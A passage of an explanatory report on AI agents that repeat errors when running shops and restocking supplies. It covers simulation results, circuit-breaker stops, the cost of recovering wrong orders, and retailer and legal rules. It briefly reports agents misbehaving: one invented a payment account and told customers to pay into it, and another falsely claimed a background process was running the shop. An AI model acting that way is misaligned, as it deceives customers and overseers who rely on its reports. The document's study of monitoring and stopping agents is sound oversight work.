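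Some agents also repeated mistakes in bulk. The two weakest at running the shop, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, often used scripts that sent many restocking, shipping and refund commands at once, based on outdated information. Muse averaged 0.34 in runs with these scripts and 0.43 when it issued commands one at a time. Muse may have chosen scripts in harder situations, so this difference doesn't prove that scripts caused the lower scores.

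A fixed set of rules that the researchers wrote for the shop scored 0.764 on average, compared with 0.708 for human experts and 0.700 for the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The rules had an advantage because the researchers knew how the simulation worked. Still, simple software can evidently handle routine tasks that capable models fail to do, and an alert for low stock with no open order would have flagged the Gemini run long before it reached zero.

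Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on shorter versions of the task. The training helped it ship more orders on time and handle more returns, but it placed even fewer purchase orders than before.

Real shops provide a few more direct examples of recurring errors. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase of an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. An employee asked why the shop gave staff a 25% discount when they were nearly all of its customers. The agent agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also made up a payment account and for a time told customers to send their money there. This error was systematic because each instance came from the same made-up fact.

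The discounts show that an agent can acknowledge a repeated error without correcting it. Anthropic says learning and memory were major difficulties in this phase, so the decision to stop may never have reached the agent's later conversations. When the restocking company's manager finds an error, they should change the stored instruction or the software rather than accept the agent's assurance that it won't happen again.

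Results improved in the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the shops expanded to New York and London. The newer models probably helped, but Anthropic also gave Claudius better tools, such as an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request. Because these changes happened over the same period, the results don't show how much each contributed. Claudius still had no access to payments, so a person saw every purchase before it went ahead.

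Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in these experiments, has since given its agents more freedom. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes an agent built on Claude that manages a San Francisco shop with $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees. Andon Labs' founders say they want to find out where such agents fail and that they monitor every interaction.

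At the Stockholm café run by the AI agent Mona, people seem to have noticed most of the mistakes. Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that staff described over-ordering as a recurring problem and mentioned large quantities of toilet paper. In an account quoted by Willison, staff told Mona that they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. PYMNTS adds that Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and placed expensive emergency orders instead.

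A company can't use these experiments to estimate its own agent's error rate. StoreBench simulates a single clothes shop with invented demand, and its results depended heavily on the setup. When the same models ran the shop for a full year under a different agent program, with other settings and no sudden shocks, four of them scored above 0.96. Yet in four of nine year-long attempts, Gemini claimed that a background process was running the shop and waited instead of acting. Anthropic's shops had real customers, but many were employees who enjoyed tricking the agent, and a glove supplier is unlikely to behave that way.

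Small shops are better for revealing unexpected kinds of failure, while simulations are better for comparing agents because they can repeat a situation many times. The restocking company can combine the two by replaying its own records with a planted fault, such as five orders in a row at an outdated price. If the agent has access to the invoices and still places the sixth order, the company knows it can't count on the agent to report the error. Even if the agent stops, the company should keep the charts running, because the agent might miss the next fault.

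## Stopping the agent and recovering the money

Suppose a supplier that receives a tenth of the restocking company's orders renumbers its catalogue. The company's product table still has the old numbers, so every order to that supplier brings goods in the wrong size or material. The first wrong goods arrive after three days. Storeroom staff report five wrong deliveries over the next six hours, which triggers an alert on that supplier's chart, and the manager takes another six hours to stop the orders. Over those three and a half days, the agent places 70 wrong orders, worth $10,500.

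An automatic stop is a rule that halts some or all ordering when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. If the alarm had triggered one, the company would have avoided the last five orders. An automatic stop prevents more wrong orders when nobody is at work. If the alarm sounds at 18:00 on Friday and the manager doesn't see it until 09:00 on Monday, the agent places more than 50 wrong orders in between.

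### From the alarm to the restart

1. The software holds new orders that share the suspected cause. This has to include automatic retries and orders already waiting in a delay period, which would otherwise still go out.
2. Unrelated ordering continues, in this case 180 orders a day to the other suppliers.
3. Someone lists the affected orders by searching the order provenance for every order that used the old product numbers. The search should go back to the day the supplier changed its catalogue, because the first complaint came three days later.
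4. The company cancels whatever it still can, oldest first. With a 24-hour cancellation period, one of the wrong orders becomes too old about every 72 minutes, so this shouldn't wait for a complete list.
5. Someone corrects the cause, here by updating the product table.
6. The company replays the 70 orders as a test and checks that each one now produces the right goods.
7. The agent restarts in stages, as in its first release, beginning with a few orders that a person confirms.

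The storeroom still needs the goods that the 70 orders were meant to supply, but resending those orders with new product numbers would be a mistake, because needs have changed since the agent placed them. Once the stock records are correct, the agent should work out new orders from current stock. If the records list twelve boxes of large gloves as medium, the agent will count too many medium gloves and could fail to order the ones the storeroom needs.

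### A narrow stop or a full stop

A narrow stop holds only the orders that share the suspected cause, while a full stop holds every order. The better choice depends on how much a delayed order costs and how likely the company is to be wrong about the cause.

Suppose one delayed order in 20 leads to a shortage that costs $80 in express delivery and lost work, so delaying a correct order by a day costs $4 on average. Suppose also that a wrong order costs about $50 once it is too late to cancel. If the company stops the wrong group of orders, the fault keeps producing 20 wrong orders a day.

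| Cost per day of the stop | Right guess | Wrong guess | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow stop (20 orders a day) | almost nothing | $1,080 | $80 |
| Full stop (200 orders a day) | $720 | $720 | $800 |

On these figures, the full stop is cheaper only if the chance of a wrong guess is above two thirds (720 ÷ 1,080). If the agent is buying cases instead of boxes and each wrong order costs ten times as much, that threshold falls to about 7%.

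Stopping all orders for an hour also does little harm, because it holds about eight orders and nearly all of them can wait. A company that has no idea of the cause can stop everything, spend the hour searching its records, and then release the orders that look unaffected. Stopping first also avoids the mistake of Knight Capital's staff, who attempted a repair while the router was still trading.

The harm from stopping the agent grows faster as the stop gets longer. With eight boxes of gloves left in the storeroom, an order can wait only one day, so stopping all orders from Friday evening to Monday morning would leave the storeroom without gloves for about a day and a half. The company can avoid this by keeping a short list of goods that staff may buy by hand while the agent is stopped.

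False alarms cost little by comparison. At the estimated rate for four sets of charts, one every 94 days, the company would have about four a year. If each led to a one-day stop, they would cost about $320 a year with narrow stops and $3,200 with full ones. The low cost of narrow stops is a good reason to let software impose them without waiting for a person.

### Circuit breakers in tiers

A company can use different kinds of stop depending on the risk. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes circuit breakers, which automatically slow or halt AI agents when a measure of risk crosses a threshold. The mildest would raise the cost of transactions or limit how often particular agents can send requests. The strongest would pause all non-essential activity. After a halt, someone would analyze the problem, and full operation would resume only once they had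 classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

This proposal is for future markets in which many agents trade with each other, and the paper does not test whether it works. The same idea is easy to apply to one company's agent. The triggers below are invented.

| Tier | Trigger | Action | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | One supplier's share of orders doubles in a day | Limit that supplier to its usual 20 orders a day | The buyer on duty |
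| Hold | A chart reaches its threshold | Hold every order that shares the suspected cause | The manager |
| Full stop | Nobody can tell which orders the fault affects | Hold everything except urgent goods | The manager and a second person |

The software should be able to go straight to a full stop. If a broken feed makes every order wrong, the agent places $1,250 of wrong orders an hour, and the total would keep growing while the software worked up through the tiers.

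Tomašev and colleagues also point out that stopping an agent isn't enough if it has started other processes or delegated work to other agents. The restocking agent might have asked a second agent to collect offers and accept the best one. If every order must go through the same ordering software, the company can block both agents' orders there. It should test this with a dummy alarm, as it does its spending limits.

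### Who may restart the agent

Anyone in the storeroom should be able to stop the agent, because an unnecessary hour-long stop does very little harm. Restarting it is riskier, so only a few named people should be able to do that. The agent should never be able to restart itself, because it would keep treating its product table as correct even if the table were wrong.

Before she restarts the orders, the manager should know what caused the error and have successfully replayed the affected orders. If she can't find the cause, she can restart with a person approving each order to that supplier. If the alarm was false, she only has to check the orders that set it off and release the rest. She should still record the reason, so that restarting doesn't become a habit.

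After a full stop of one day, the company has 200 held orders worth $30,000, plus the next day's 200 orders. Releasing them all on the same day would exceed its $40,000 daily limit. Keeping the limit leaves room for $10,000 of held orders a day, so the backlog takes three days to clear, and the goods that will run out soonest should go first. A narrow stop holds only 20 orders, worth $3,000, which fit within the limit. As after any hold, the software should recheck prices and stock before releasing any orders.

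The chart for the affected supplier can also restart at 3.5, half its threshold, instead of zero. It will then trigger an alarm after three wrong orders in a row rather than five, which is useful just after a repair that may not have worked.

### What the company gets back from 70 wrong orders

The shares in this table are assumptions, and a company should replace them with its own suppliers' terms. The 24-hour cancellation period covers the last 20 orders. The company returns 70% of the other 50 orders, keeps 20% at a discount and can do nothing with the remaining 10%.

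| Outcome | Orders | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | 20 | $3,000 | $0 |
| Returned, at a cost of 20% for carriage and fees | 35 | $5,250 | $1,050 |
| Kept at a discount | 10 | $1,500 | $450 |
| Written off | 5 | $750 | $750 |
| Staff time, 15 minutes for each of 50 orders | | | $375 |
| Total | 70 | $10,500 | $2,625 |

The company paid $150 for each of the ten orders it keeps. The goods are worth half that, and the supplier refunds $30 per order, so the company loses $45 on each. The total loss is 25% of the exposure, not counting any shortages while the right goods are on their way.

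Returns affect the size of the loss most. If the supplier refused every return and the company had no use for the 35 orders, the loss would be $6,825, or 65% of the exposure. Staff can reduce the cost of returns by turning parcels away at the door, if the supplier allows it.

Sending goods back can cost more than it recovers. If the fault had been an old price list and the company had overpaid by $12 an order, its loss would be $840. Returning each order would cost $30, so the company should keep the goods and ask the supplier for a credit.

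### Why repetition makes recovery harder

When an agent repeats a mistake across many orders, each order has its own return deadline. Suppose the goods sit unopened on a shelf, delivery takes three days, and the supplier accepts returns for 30 days after delivery. The company can then return each order until 33 days after the agent placed it. The table shows what the company can do when it finds the error later.

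| Error found after | Wrong orders | Can cancel | Can return | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 days | 70 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 days | 800 | 20 | 640 | 140 |
| 60 days | 1,200 | 20 | 640 | 540 |

From day 33 onwards, each day's delay puts another 20 orders, worth $3,000, beyond the deadline.

Legal deadlines also differ in when they start. UK consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of receiving the goods. US consumers generally have 60 days to dispute a credit card billing error, counted from the first statement that shows it. Charges on the same statement share a deadline, but an error that runs for three months appears on several statements and so has several deadlines. After a three-week holiday, a UK household may find that the deadline has passed for its agent's first wrong orders but not for the later ones.

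Each card dispute covers an individual charge, so 50 wrong orders can mean 50 disputes, each with its own evidence of what the customer asked for and what arrived. The customer can reuse the explanation of what caused the errors, but the bank may decide some disputes differently from others.

A late review can also look like acceptance. Stern and Greenwood write in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that customers who pass up a chance to correct an agent's error have arguably ratified the purchase, meaning they have adopted it as their own. They are writing about people who use another company's shopping agent, but a supplier could make the same argument against the restocking company. If the manager reviewed the orders on three Mondays, paid the invoices and let staff use some of the gloves, she would struggle to claim in the fourth week that the company never wanted them.

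A buyer who finds one wrong order should send the supplier a written notice covering every order that may share the cause, without waiting to check them all. Staff should set the goods aside unused.

### Target's terms

A retailer's terms may decide whether a consumer has to pay for an agent's mistakes. In March 2026, the US retailer Target changed its terms to cover purchases by AI agents. If a customer authorises an agent, its purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you", TechSpot reports.

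Target's terms also require customers to review what the agent does and promptly notify both the agent and Target of anything they believe is unauthorised (quoted in Futurism's *Damaged Goods*). Target doesn't guarantee that an agent will act exactly as the customer intends, and tells customers to check their orders regularly (ConductAtlas). Customers can stop an agent at any time by revoking its access in their account settings (ConductAtlas). This ends the agent's permission to act, but customers should still cancel any unwanted orders separately.

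TechSpot interprets Target's terms as making customers pay for the wrong items. That seems right for the initial charge, but it doesn't mean they have to keep the goods. Street (2026) writes that Target applies the same rules to an agent's purchases as to the customer's own, which suggests its normal returns policy applies. A customer whose agent bought the wrong headphones could then return them, but would have a weak case if they told the bank the payment was unauthorised.

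This distinction matters because US law typically limits consumers' liability for unauthorised payments to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card if they notify the bank in time, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*. The law firm says the first question in a dispute would be whether the agent stayed within the authority the customer gave it, although courts have yet to apply these principles to autonomous AI systems. An instruction to buy two concert tickets for up to $400 each sets a clear boundary, but almost any glove order could fall within an instruction to keep the storeroom stocked.

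### American Express's cover for agent errors

On 14 April 2026, American Express announced that it would protect customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error. Luke Gebb, its head of global innovation, gave Digital Commerce 360 (2026) the example of a customer who asks for green shoes and gets a non-refundable red pair. American Express would credit the customer and also back a merchant that had made no mistake.

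The announcement describes future cover. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets several conditions:

- The customer must have a US card issued by American Express, and the agent must be registered with the company and use its developer kit.
- The agent must send American Express a record of what the customer wanted, which the customer has approved.
- The purchase must differ from that record.
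- The customer must first try to return the goods, where that is possible.

The cover would include the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error. American Express may reject claims based on a subjective wish, such as "best" or "really nice", and it can change the terms at any time.

In October, American Express published Intent Intelligence, a framework for recording what the customer wants. The customer approves limits such as the merchant and the maximum budget, and the agent receives a payment credential tied to them, according to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*. But ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the framework had no live integrations that month and that American Express had yet to publish the full terms of the cover. Relying on this protection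 would be unwise until both exist.

Even then it would cover some systematic errors better than others. If the approved record specifies medium gloves and the agent buys large ones, the difference is easy to prove. If the agent uses an old price list and overpays by 8%, the order may still match the record because it is within the budget. Twelve identical orders might each match it too, unless the record limits the total. An instruction to buy the "cheapest" product is less subjective than one to buy the "best", but the customer would need evidence of the other prices at the time to prove a breach.

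American Express mentions refilling a business's inventory as a use for agents. But the restocking company might get nothing from the scheme if it buys on account and pays by invoice, because it would have no card charge to claim for.

### The UK guidance

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK consumer law, covers businesses that use agents to deal with their customers, for example to recommend products or process refunds. A business is as responsible for its agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. It has to monitor the agent and correct problems quickly, especially when the agent deals with many people. A breach of consumer law can lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

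This helps shoppers when a retailer's agent misleads them about a price, but the guidance doesn't cover mistakes by a buyer's own agent. If the comparison with an employee also applied to the buyer's agent, the buyer would probably be responsible for its mistakes, just as a company usually is when its purchasing clerk orders the wrong gloves.

Laurence Booth, who runs the UK payments company Trust Payments, told ABC Money that British payment and dispute rules largely assume a person is making the purchase. His company would benefit from clearer rules, but his description fits the guidance, which does not settle this case.

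### The US rule on electronic errors

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act makes it hard for a company to disown its agent's orders. According to Stern and Greenwood, the act is a 1999 model law that 49 US states have enacted. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract without any person knowing. The official comments give an example almost identical to this case, in which a company programs a computer to order goods when it receives inventory information, and the resulting purchase order counts as the company's own.

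Arizona State Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* is one state's version of the exception for errors in Section 10. If a person types 100 instead of 10 on an automated website that offers no chance to correct the number, they can get out of the order by promptly telling the seller, following reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not using or benefiting from them. A seller can't remove this right by contract.

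The rule may not cover errors by a buyer's own agent. It applies to an error "made by the individual" while dealing with another person's electronic agent. When a shopping agent buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, to use Stern and Greenwood's example, the agent made the error, not the individual. According to the official comments, the rule covers only errors by individuals, and other rules, including the general law of mistake, govern an electronic agent's errors.

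Stern and Greenwood read the section more broadly. They argue that it lets customers reverse an agent's purchase if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error, though they call the implications "complex and largely untested". Their reading would be fairer to consumers, who may have had no chance to see the order, but the comments' narrower reading is closer to the words of the act. Even under the broad reading, the rule probably wouldn't cover an agent that lets its user review each order. The restocking company has an even weaker case because it isn't an individual.

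The general law of mistake gives the buyer a little more help. Stern and Greenwood explain that a buyer may be able to cancel a contract based on a serious mistake if the buyer didn't bear the risk of it and the seller knew or had reason to know of it. Repeated orders could help show that the seller had reason to know. One order for twelve boxes of gloves looks normal, but a supplier that receives ten such orders in a week from a small storeroom might have reason to suspect a fault. The supplier could equally argue that the buyer had ten chances to notice the fault.

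### The supplier's side

In the catalogue example, the supplier received 70 valid orders and shipped the correct goods for each. It paid for packing and delivery, and may have turned away other customers for the same goods. The 20% that the company pays on returns covers some of this. If the company disputed the card charges instead and kept the goods, the supplier could lose both the goods and the money.

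Merchants often bear this loss. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that, under card network rules, a bank that refunds a customer for an unauthorised payment can recover the money from the merchant unless the merchant can prove authorisation. Authorisation is harder to prove when an agent made the purchase, so the firm expects merchants to block agents with their existing fraud controls. etailment's *American Express* (2026) points out that a shop can fulfil an order correctly and still receive a complaint that the agent ignored its instructions. A record of what the customer approved would help to settle such a complaint.

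American Express says it will also protect merchants from such claims when the agent made the error within an approved transaction. It would treat a purchase by a compromised agent as fraud, according to *American Express's ACE Developer Kit* (Mușat, 2026).

The supplier is sometimes partly to blame. If it renumbered the catalogue without telling anyone, the company has a good argument for free returns. If the supplier gave a month's notice and nobody updated the product table, the company should expect to pay for the returns.

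### What a business should agree in advance

Most consumer protections don't help a business buyer. Target's debit card, for example, is only for personal, family or household purchases. Between two companies, who pays usually depends on their contract, and many standard contracts are written as if a person placed each order.

A company that built its agent on another firm's AI model may not be able to recover the loss from that firm either. Stern and Greenwood found that many model providers place much of the liability on the business that builds the agent.

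The restocking company can ask each large supplier for a few specific terms:

- It can cancel any order until the supplier ships it, rather than for 24 hours.
- When several wrong orders share a cause, it can return them all within 90 days of delivery at a fixed fee.
- The supplier gives notice before it changes product numbers or pack sizes.
- The supplier asks for confirmation before it ships more than twice the usual quantity.

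The last term may have legal force of its own. Under section 10 of the US act, if two parties agree on a procedure to detect errors in transmission and only one follows it, the party that followed it can get out of an order if the procedure would have caught the error. This rule covers machine errors and applies to businesses as well as individuals. It would help a buyer if software changed an order from 100 boxes to 1,000 on the way to the supplier, but perhaps not if the agent itself chose the wrong number.

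Suppliers may charge more for these terms or refuse them to a small customer. The longer return period is probably the most valuable. If the company found the catalogue error after 40 days, it could still recover up to $16,800 by returning the 140 orders that would otherwise be too old.
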